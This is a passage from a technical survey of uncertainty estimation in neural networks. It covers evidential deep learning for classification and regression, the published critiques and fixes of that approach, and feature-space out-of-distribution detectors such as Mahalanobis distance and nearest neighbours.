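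They then compared the methods at OOD detection, running each one five times. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, items of clothing, TinyImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10 test images with blur, shuffled pixels or altered contrast. Each distilled network was trained to imitate 100 others, by a procedure explained at the end of this section.

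| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL prior network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Distilled ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Belief matching does very well here, although its evidence has a fixed target and it is trained without OOD images. A score can rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones without being a sound measure of ignorance. The results on CIFAR-100 were much weaker. Belief matching scored 71.5% on house numbers and 64.8% on corrupted images, while Sensoy and colleagues' method scored 68.7% on house numbers and 50.5%, which is chance level, on corrupted images.

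Two further findings support the view that OOD behaviour depends more on the network than on the loss. On two-dimensional data, belief matching failed to distinguish regions with training points from regions without them, although it used the same loss that worked so well on CIFAR-10. The prior network's 72.6% on house numbers is also far below the 98.2% that Malinin and Gales obtained with the same OOD training set. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using the statistics of each training batch. Detection improved when they removed the batch normalisation layers.

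### Evidence as an energy score

If the spread isn't epistemic uncertainty, its success at OOD detection needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues find one in energy-based OOD detection, a method from 2020 that gives each input an energy of

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(oₖ)

where oₖ is the logit for class k. Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. In a prior network the parameters are αₖ = exp(oₖ), so the energy is −log S. Vacuity is K/S, which rises and falls with −log S, so the two scores put inputs in exactly the same order and have the same AUROC.

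The training aims also match. The energy method trains with an ordinary classification loss plus penalties that push energy below one threshold for familiar images and above another for a set of OOD images. With thresholds of −log ν and −log K, these penalties nearly reproduce the prior network's targets, which are a total concentration of about ν for familiar inputs and K for unfamiliar ones.

S corresponds less closely to what the network does not know when a method trains without OOD images, because nothing in the loss lowers S on unfamiliar inputs. But the loss does fix the level of S on the training data, which ordinary softmax training leaves undetermined, so an unfamiliar image can stand out if the network happens to give it a lower S.

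The choice of λ fits this reading better than it fits reading evidence as counts. Shen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always gave better OOD detection. At 0.0001, the target for every training image is about 10,000 units of evidence, a quarter of the 40,000 images the network trained on. That number makes little sense as a count of similar examples seen, but a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is easier to detect.

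Shen and colleagues also replaced the reverse-KL loss with a plain squared error between log α and the logarithm of a target with ν units of evidence for the labelled class. Networks trained this way detected OOD inputs and ambiguous images about as well as with the original loss, so the Dirichlet theory behind that loss seems to contribute little to the ranking.

### Why labels cannot teach the spread

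The earlier critiques explain why changing the loss is unlikely to help. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) notes that statisticians would normally fit a Dirichlet to a sample of probability lists, but each input has only one true list of class probabilities, so no such sample can exist. The training set also contains only labels, not the probabilities themselves.

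Without a KL penalty, the network becomes completely overconfident. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice and tails once. With a convex loss such as squared error, the loss from predicting the average of several probabilities is never higher than the average loss from predicting each one. The best Dirichlet is therefore infinitely narrow at 2/3, after only three tosses. One of the two terms in Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss is the variance of the Dirichlet, so the network can always lower the loss by reducing the variance while keeping the mean fixed. A KL penalty keeps the Dirichlet from collapsing to a point, but its width then depends on λ.

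Bengs and colleagues call a second-order distribution faithful if its uncertainty decreases on average with more data and it eventually narrows to a single point. According to Shen and colleagues, two of the three theorems in the 2022 paper have faulty proofs, because they take the differential entropy of an infinitely narrow distribution to be 0. The correct value is −∞, because a uniform density on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to 0. With this correction, the claim that a small λ keeps the uncertainty from decreasing no longer stands. The main criticism remains, because the fixed target keeps some width for every positive λ, which strengthens the claim that a large λ prevents convergence.

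A broader negative result followed a year later. Ordinary probabilities can be learned from labels because proper scoring rules exist, meaning losses whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster states the true probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a similar loss could reward an honest second-order distribution, and concluded that no meaningful one seems to exist. Their definition makes the difficulty easy to see. If a forecaster's belief is Q and the stated distribution is R, the expected loss is

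E_{p∼Q}[Σₖ pₖ · loss(R, k)] = Σₖ E_Q[pₖ] · loss(R, k)

The right side depends on Q only through its mean. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin might hold belief (1, 1), and one who has tossed it about two thousand times might hold belief (1000, 1000). Both beliefs have a mean of one half, so any statement R has the same expected loss for both forecasters. A loss of this kind therefore cannot make a wide distribution the single best answer for the first forecaster and a narrow one the single best answer for the second.

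These arguments give no numerical standard to compare learned evidence with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) supplies one, called the reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions at x that would result from training an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh training set of size N. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training data. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that this spread is the true epistemic uncertainty, because it changes with the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

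They approximated it in a simulation with a single input feature x and two classes. The probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training data covered only x between 0 and 0.5. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 points) and compared the resulting spread with the output of evidential networks for x from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, a network trained on the averaged loss gave an almost infinitely narrow distribution. With λ = 0.01 the distribution was wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no data. The distance from the reference changed little across five nonzero values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.5.

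Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget. Minimising the penalised loss is equivalent to minimising the unpenalised loss while holding the total uncertainty over the training points at a level set by λ. If that level is too low, the network cannot match the reference, however well it is trained.

In 40 runs on the same 1,000 points, the parameters learned without a penalty were still growing after 15,000 passes over the data, so the apparent amount of evidence also depended on when training stopped. Other methods apply the loss to the mean prediction instead of averaging it over the Dirichlet, so the loss does not determine the amount of evidence. For example, parameters of (9, 1) and (900, 100) have the same mean and therefore the same loss. Repeated runs of these methods on identical data ended with very different parameter values.

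In practice, this criticism applies only to the size of the score. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only a ranking, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. They hypothesize that the scores may act as estimates of density in feature space.

### Replies that change the meaning of the score

One reply is that the score need not shrink with more data, because designers intend it to be low on familiar inputs and high elsewhere, and a constant level on familiar inputs does no harm. This is reasonable if the score is used only to tell whether the model has seen similar inputs. But it means accepting that the score does not show whether more data would change the answer, so it cannot help someone choose which familiar images to label next. The loss also does not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs unless training includes suitable OOD examples.

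Liu, Gao and colleagues (*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, preprint, May 2026) develop the same position in Bayesian terms. A full Bayesian treatment would average over all plausible settings of the network's weights, and they reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about those weights. An evidential network has one fixed setting, so its output omits this uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty, which they call distributional, is about the class probabilities when the weights are fixed, and they accept that it doesn't vanish with infinite data. Evidence then acts as a pseudo-count in a tempered Bayesian update, in which each label counts as 1/λ observations instead of one.

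They support the new name by showing that for large S the mutual information of a Dirichlet is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), in natural units. For (91, 11) the approximation gives 0.0049 and the exact value is 0.0048. In their experiments, vacuity closely followed mutual information and variance on clean images and as they added snow, brightness, pixelation or noise. This agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because all three scores come from the same Dirichlet and depend mainly on S. The ensemble in the same experiment is a more informative comparison, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty followed a different trend from the evidential scores, as the critics would expect.

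The reformulated method keeps the full KL penalty, changes its weight during training, and lets the strength of the prior vary with the total evidence. Liu and colleagues tested OOD detection from CIFAR-10 using the area under the precision-recall curve, which also summarizes how well a score ranks inputs. With house numbers as the OOD set, their vacuity score reached 92.6%, against 85.0% for the strongest earlier variant. With CIFAR-100, it reached 85.4%, against 87.7%. Their scores varied by 5 to 6 points between runs, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The reformulation keeps the premise about the fixed target but avoids the conclusion by no longer calling the spread epistemic.

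*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) replaces the ordinary Dirichlet output with a flexible Dirichlet, a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, each with extra concentration on one class. The mixture can represent "probably a 1, or else probably a 7" as two separate peaks. This may describe some inputs better, but it doesn't by itself fix either premise. An ordinary Dirichlet is a special case of the flexible one, so under the loss derived above the best output would still be the Dirichlet with parameters α₀ + νη.

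### Distilling many networks into one

The most direct fix is to replace the fixed target with one that depends on the data. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential training leaves out uncertainty about the model, and that a single network can learn this uncertainty through distillation, by imitating the outputs of other networks. Earlier versions imitate either an ensemble or the repeated passes of a dropout network. Shen and colleagues add a version based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training images, and train an ordinary classifier on each. The classifiers produce 100 lists of class probabilities for every training image, and the final network learns to output the Dirichlet that makes those lists most likely.

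These lists are the sample of probabilities that labels alone cannot provide. The 2023 result about scoring rules doesn't apply here because it covers only losses that compare an output with a label.

A coin example shows why the total concentration S can now grow with the data. If the true probability of heads is 0.9, the frequency of heads in N tosses has a variance of 0.09/N across repeated experiments. A Dirichlet with mean 0.9 has a variance of 0.09/(S + 1), so matching the two gives S = N − 1. Subsets of a single dataset are more alike than fresh datasets, and with 80% subsets the variance is only a quarter as large, so S is about 4N. The spread still shrinks at the right rate as N grows, but it is too narrow for S to be a literal count of tosses. The factor of four may not apply to neural networks, because they also differ in their random starting weights.

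In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty of the distilled bootstrap fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. The distilled bootstrap's advantage in practical tasks was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 94.9% AUROC over the four OOD sets in the table, against 94.3% for belief matching. Distillation helped more on CIFAR-100, where the distilled bootstrap reached 78.1% on house numbers and 68.4% on corrupted images, about 7 and 4 points above belief matching. When the highest class probability was used to detect each model's own mistakes on CIFAR-100, the distilled bootstrap had an AUROC of 85.7%, slightly below Fisher-EDL's 86.1%. It also had fewer mistakes to detect, because its accuracy was much higher, at 65.4% against 55.9%.

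Prediction still takes only one forward pass, but the developer has to train 100 classifiers first. Training fewer would take less compute, but out-of-distribution (OOD) detection improved as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100.

Distillation solves the fixed-target problem only where there are training inputs. The networks may disagree sharply about a picture of a shirt, but the final network is trained only on their predictions for digits, so its output for the shirt still depends on how it extrapolates.

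## Evidence in regression

A Dirichlet distribution needs a fixed list of classes, so it can't describe a network that predicts a number, such as the distance to an object or the force on an atom. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended the evidential approach to such networks using a second-order distribution with four parameters. But the likelihood that trains the network determines only three combinations of the four, so it doesn't determine how to divide the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

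### Four outputs

Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's noon temperature from a weather chart, and the temperatures that follow similar charts have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A network can learn to output a mean and a variance, a technique that dates from 1994. The variance then estimates aleatoric uncertainty, but the output doesn't show how well the network knows the mean. Amini and colleagues treat both μ and σ² as unknown, and their network outputs a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over them:

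σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ given σ² ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

- γ is the predicted value.
- ν, which must be positive, acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the mean.
- α, which must exceed 1, expresses how precisely the variance is known. It corresponds to 2α imaginary observations.
- β, which must be positive, sets the scale of the variance.

The two uncertainties follow from the moments of this distribution:

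aleatoric = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/ν. If the network outputs γ = 20, ν = 7, α = 3 and β = 7, it predicts 20 °C with an aleatoric variance of 3.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5.

### The training loss

The training data contain temperatures but no values of μ or σ², so the loss must use the probability of a temperature y given the four outputs. For a fixed σ², the mean μ varies around γ with variance σ²/ν, and the weather adds noise with variance σ². The temperature y is therefore normally distributed with mean γ and variance σ²(1 + 1/ν).

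The next step averages over σ². Its inverse-gamma density is proportional to (σ²)^(−α − 1) · exp(−β/σ²). Multiplying this by the normal density and integrating over σ² gives

p(y) ∝ [β + ν(y − γ)² / (2(1 + ν))]^(−(α + 1/2))

This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has 2α degrees of freedom, its centre is γ, and its squared width is

w² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

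The loss adds a penalty to the negative logarithm of this density:

L = −log p(y) + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

The penalty multiplies the size of the error by the total evidence, so it lowers ν and α where the network predicts badly. In the example above, if the temperature is 23 °C, the penalty is 3 · 17 = 51, times λ. Amini and colleagues could not reuse the KL penalty from classification, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. They tried replacing zero with a tiny amount of evidence, but the results depended heavily on the amount chosen.

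Developers have to choose λ by hand. On a toy problem, Amini and colleagues found that uncertainty away from the training data fell to zero when λ was too small and was inflated when λ was too large. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a study of Earth-system applications, describes a similar trade-off, with overfitting at small values.

### Two answers that fit equally well

The Student-t distribution depends on γ, α and the quantity β(1 + ν)/ν. A network can therefore change ν without affecting the likelihood, provided it also changes β to compensate. Here are two outputs that both predict 20 °C:

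| ν | α | β | w² | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/7 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The two outputs assign the same probability to every possible temperature, so no quantity of temperature records can distinguish them. But they call for different responses, because with ν = 7 most of the uncertainty comes from the weather and more data would help little, while with ν = 1/7 most of it comes from ignorance. The two variances add up to 4 in both rows, the variance of the Student-t distribution. The likelihood determines this total but not how to divide it between the two variances.

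Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identified this ambiguity and showed that the penalty does not resolve it sensibly. The total evidence is 17 in the upper row and 3.3 in the lower one, so the penalty favours the smaller ν whatever the data. As ν falls towards zero and β shrinks to match, the likelihood stays the same and the penalty keeps falling. The epistemic share of the total uncertainty, 1/(1 + ν), approaches 100%, so a perfect optimiser would end up attributing all the randomness of the weather to ignorance.

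This flaw differs from the fixed target in classification. Shen and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover Amini and colleagues' loss, although it covers two other regression methods, which use a normal-inverse-gamma distribution or its multi-dimensional counterpart.

### Why the method still gives useful scores

Amini and colleagues compared evidential regression with dropout and an ensemble on nine standard tabular datasets, each split at random 20 times. They scored each method by the negative log-likelihood of held-out values, which is low when the method gives high probability to the values that occurred. The evidential network was best or statistically tied for best on all nine datasets, and took roughly a quarter to a third of the ensemble's running time. But the negative log-likelihood is computed from the Student-t distribution alone, so it would be the same for both rows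 of the table above and can't test the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

In their larger experiment, Amini and colleagues trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs, using more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes. The evidential network had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty also rose on outdoor driving scenes, about as clearly as the other methods' did. In their reply to reviewers, they conceded that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on experiments like this one instead.

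Meinert and colleagues examined the training process to find the source of these results. They repeated a toy experiment of Amini and colleagues, in which a small network learns y = x³ from 1,000 noisy points with x between −4 and 4. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. In 50 runs from different random starts, epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training interval, as in the original experiment. But the aleatoric estimate, which should have been a constant 3, formed a peak about 0.7 high. The width w of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the total spread but divided it incorrectly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

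The penalty lowers ν at a rate proportional to the current error, so ν falls further where the network is slow to fit the data and errors stay large for longer. Most of this decrease happens in the first few epochs. The epistemic score therefore largely reflects how quickly the network learned each region. In this example, the early errors are probably largest near the ends of the interval, where x³ is far from zero, which may help explain why the score is high just beyond them.

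The ambiguity helps to preserve this record. When Meinert and colleagues combined the penalty with a likelihood that did not depend on ν, the optimiser drove ν almost to zero and the signal disappeared. In the Student-t likelihood, ν, α and β jointly set the width, so the optimiser has to adjust them together and ν falls more slowly. By the time the width is right, the errors are small and the penalty is weak. Shen and colleagues also conclude that the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

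The evidence values also cannot be read as counts of observations. Within the training interval, α settled near 2, equivalent to about four imaginary observations of the variance. With normally distributed noise, α should be much higher, because a Student-t distribution approaches a normal one only as α grows. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Jürgens and colleagues compared a normal-inverse-gamma network with the spread of repeatedly trained networks and reached a compatible result. The network reproduced the average prediction well but not the epistemic uncertainty, and regularisation did not help.

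### Corrections and their limits

Meinert and colleagues propose using the width w as the aleatoric standard deviation and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. Both temperature outputs have w = 1.63, so the aleatoric estimate no longer depends on the arbitrary division. But 1/√ν is 0.38 for one and 2.65 for the other, so the epistemic measure still depends on a parameter that the likelihood does not determine.

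They also change the penalty, because noisy data produce large errors even when the network knows the mean well. Dividing each error by w removes much of this effect. A simpler version of the loss replaces the Student-t with a normal distribution of variance σ² = β/ν:

L′ = log σ² + (1 + λν) · (y − γ)² / σ²

To test it, they trained a network on a flat line with one narrow spike, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the spike and 0.1 to the right. The network could not fit the spike, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and equal on both sides. With the original penalty it was uneven, because the noise affected the epistemic estimate. The new loss made the uncertainty symmetric, but its results in the cubic experiment varied considerably more between runs. The new loss also shares the original weakness, since for any given σ² it is lowest when ν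 is zero.

On the indoor depth data, Meinert and colleagues reused Amini and colleagues' code and changed only the uncertainty formula. The original epistemic score was nearly the same as w, while 1/√ν was less useful. They then trained an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance, with no evidential penalty. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps, but after 45,000 it was less well calibrated and better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes. They suspect that the predicted spread is too large wherever the network's errors are large, so an aleatoric estimate could stand in for an epistemic one when the true noise is small. They consider the evidential method valuable where a high score only has to trigger a fallback, such as human review, but do not claim to have repaired it.

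Evidential regression also learns poorly from inputs where its uncertainty is high, a problem similar to the one in the zero-evidence region of classification. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a term to the loss to correct this.

### Comparisons with ensembles and dropout

Some of the most detailed recent tests come from chemistry and materials science. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, predicted the forces on atoms, which molecular simulations need at every step. A force has three components, so their network outputs a 3 × 3 covariance matrix in place of β. The ambiguity remains because their counterpart of ν, called κ, enters the likelihood only as a factor of (1 + 1/κ) on that matrix, so rescaling the matrix can again offset a change in κ.

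They compared the network with an ensemble of five on liquid water, using a random held-out set, and on silica glass, using a deliberately shifted test set. The glass networks trained on 1,000 structures simulated at low temperature and slow deformation, and were tested on structures simulated at higher temperature and faster deformation. The table gives the mean absolute force error and the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error, which is 1 if the uncertainty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 if it is uninformative.

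| Test data | Ensemble error | Evidential error | Ensemble rank correlation | Evidential rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | 0.386 | 0.471 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Silica glass, shifted | 1.059 | 1.559 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

The evidential network ranked its errors better than the ensemble ranked its own on water, and about as well on the shifted glass, in less than a quarter of the computing time per prediction. A network can rank its errors well without dividing the uncertainty correctly, because a score that tracks the total spread can also identify large errors. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate in both tests, by a wide margin on the glass.

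On water, the evidential network was better calibrated than the ensemble. Its regions meant to contain 95% of the true forces contained 91.0% of them, against 25.5% for the raw ensemble. Rescaling the ensemble's uncertainty by a single factor raised its coverage to 93.1%, but its calibration error across all confidence levels was 0.256, compared with 0.114 for the evidential network. Wang and colleagues also claim the best energy score, a measure of the whole predicted distribution for which lower is better, but they report 0.68 for their network and 0.64 for the raw ensemble. An earlier evidential network that treated the three force components separately had a calibration error of 0.314, worse than the rescaled ensemble, so much of the advantage seems to come from the full covariance matrix. *EPIC* (2026), a later method for the same task, moves the evidential output from forces to energy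 and still describes evidential learning as capturing both kinds of uncertainty in one pass.

Results across a wider range of materials are much weaker. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,375 out-of-distribution tasks from six datasets, mostly by holding out clusters of similar crystals or materials from sparsely populated regions. They trained twelve network designs with both dropout and the evidential loss, then measured how well three uncertainty scores ranked the prediction errors. They used dropout as the baseline and did not test an ensemble.

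| Property | Evidential, 1 pass | Dropout, 50 passes | Combined, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Exfoliation energy | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting transition temperature | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The single-pass score beat dropout on four of the six properties, but it correlated well with error only for refractive index. The ambiguity can't explain the low correlations directly, because Tan and colleagues add the aleatoric and epistemic variances, and the likelihood determines their sum. The size of the score was also erratic. On the hardest refractive-index tasks, all twelve designs had mean errors between 1.5 and 1.7, while their average evidential variance ranged from 0.9 to 330,000. One possible cause is that α was close to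 1, which would make the divisor α − 1 close to zero.

For molecular properties, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes ensembles as a strong practical baseline for uncertainty. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that ensembles of five had substantially lower prediction errors than an evidential network on large datasets in which similar molecules have similar properties, but a 69% higher error on HOPV, a small dataset of molecules for solar cells.

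Ensembles also misjudge the size of their errors under strong shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested Bayesian, ensemble, distributional, quantile and conformal methods on seven datasets, with shifts such as concrete older than any in the training data. Among the eleven methods that always return an interval, nominal 95% intervals covered only 40% to 75% of the true values on average. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow. Improvements from tuning on familiar data were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements under the strongest shift. If evidential regression behaves the same way, choosing λ on familiar data will not ensure that its uncertainty is the right size on unfamiliar data.

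## Distance and density in feature space

Evidential networks learn their uncertainty through a training loss that usually doesn't constrain their outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Feature-space methods instead compare each new input with the training data. A developer trains an ordinary classifier, runs the training set through it once more, and stores a summary of the resulting feature vectors. For each new input, the network computes a feature vector z in the usual forward pass, and the method measures how far z lies from the stored summary. This also works with an already trained classifier, but it fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input features similar to those of the training data, a problem known as feature collapse.

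### Mahalanobis distance

Features vary more in some directions than in others, so Mahalanobis distance scales the distance from the class mean by the standard deviation in each direction. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0, 2) is closer in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.

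Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a score for neural networks:

1. Compute the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c.
2. Subtract from each training vector its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new input, compute D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class, and use the smallest value as the uncertainty score.

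D_c is the squared distance, so the two points above score 4 and 16. Squaring doesn't change the ranking.

The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the covariance Σ. Under that assumption, the log density of class c is

−½ D_c(z) + constant = −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + constant

The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when the densities are turned into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect Gaussian features in trained networks, but it is a weak reason, since other distributions also lead to linear logits. Unlike softmax, the score keeps the quadratic term, which grows in magnitude as z moves away from the data.

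With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the OOD set, the plain score had an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for softmax confidence. Lee and colleagues raised this to 99.1% with two additions. One averages scores from several layers, with weights learned from validation examples. The other changes the image slightly to improve its score and then scores it again, so the 99.1% is not a single-pass result, as it requires a gradient calculation and a second forward pass.

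### A separate Gaussian for each class

A shared covariance misstates distances when some classes are more spread out than others. If a feature has a variance of 9 in class A and 1 in class B, and the classes have equal numbers of images, the shared variance is 5. An input 3 units from either mean then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/5 = 1.8. But 3 units is only one standard deviation in class A, which is ordinary, while in class B it is three, which is unusual. Using separate variances gives squared distances of 1 for A and 9 for B.

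Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give each class its own mean and covariance, a model known as Gaussian discriminant analysis. The density at z is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ_c|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ D_c(z))

where π_c is the share of training images in class c, d is the number of features, and D_c now uses the class's own covariance Σ_c. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input. Fitting the model takes one pass through the training data and needs no OOD examples.

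Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer for class probabilities, because the Gaussians that best describe the features are generally not the ones that best predict the labels. They use the density to detect unfamiliar images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 97.9% for house numbers and 91.3% for CIFAR-100 images. Softmax entropy reached 94.4% and 89.4%, and the entropy of an ensemble of five networks reached 97.7% and 92.1%. Their network had an extra constraint against feature collapse, so the Gaussians may not be the only reason for the density's high scores. With an ImageNet classifier and the difficult ImageNet-O images, the density reached only 59.4%, and softmax entropy was at chance.

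Separate covariances also need far more data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and a common network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so D_c can't be computed without some correction.

### Directions that carry no signal

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds contributions from all directions, including those that do not help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With 1,000 independent directions, a familiar image scores about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An OOD image that is ordinary in 999 directions but five standard deviations from the mean in the other scores about 999 + 25 = 1,024. That is only about half a standard deviation above the average familiar image, so the AUROC for such images would be about 0.65.

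Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the others they looked like familiar images, and the sum over those directions swamped the difference. Relative Mahalanobis distance removes the common part:

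R(z) = min_c D_c(z) − D₀(z)

D₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features, ignoring their classes. Apart from a constant, −½R(z) is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of z under the nearest class's Gaussian and its likelihood under this single Gaussian.

In the example, suppose the classes differ only in the last direction, where the variance is 1 within a class and 100 over the whole training set. The two Gaussians are identical in the other 999 directions, so the contributions from those directions cancel. If the OOD image lies 5 units from the nearest class mean and 10 from the overall mean along the last direction, that direction adds 25 to D_c and 1 to D₀. The image therefore scores 24, while familiar images score about 0 on average.

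In the CIFAR-100 test, the subtraction raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. For a network that classifies bacterial DNA, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. Earlier in training, the plain distance had reached 66.2% on that task, but its AUROC then fell while the classifier's accuracy kept improving. Relative distance also helped with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With one pretrained on other images, it raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9%. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-100, relative distance did slightly worse than plain distance, at 93.1% compared with 94.4%. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative features.

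The subtraction can also remove useful information. If an image lies 20 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the classes don't differ, D_c and D₀ both increase by about 400, so the image's relative score hardly changes.

Another response is to discard some directions in feature space before fitting a density. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that the 512 features in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network spanned only 85 dimensions on the training data, and that 29 of those held 99.5% of the variance. They reduced the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and then fitted a separate Gaussian to each class.

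Projection can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If the familiar features lie on a floor, a point high above it projects onto a familiar spot. Ndiour and colleagues therefore also used the reconstruction error, the distance between a feature vector and its projection, which corresponds to the point's height above the floor. With a CIFAR-100 network and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, AUROC at the last layer was 73.6% with the shared covariance, 81.1% with separate Gaussians in the reduced space and 76.8% with reconstruction error. Softmax confidence gave 74.3%. Reconstruction error was less dependable across layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 96.7% at the last layer but 48.5%, slightly below chance, at an earlier one.

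Discarding the low-variance directions can remove useful signal. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, removed directions one group at a time from several pretrained models. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, most of the useful signal was in the low-variance directions.

### Nearest neighbours

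A Gaussian is a poor description of a class whose features form a curve or several clumps, because the mean can fall in an empty region. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the features of their networks, and every class failed it. Their method makes no assumption about shape:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, and store the result.
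2. Do the same to the new input's feature vector.
3. Sort the stored vectors by ordinary distance to the new one, and use the distance to the k-th nearest, r_k, as the uncertainty score.

The distance r_k from a new point to its k-th nearest training vector can also be used to estimate density. A ball of radius r_k around the point contains k of the N training vectors, so the density is roughly k / (N · volume of the ball), and a smaller r_k means a higher density. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k, which was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

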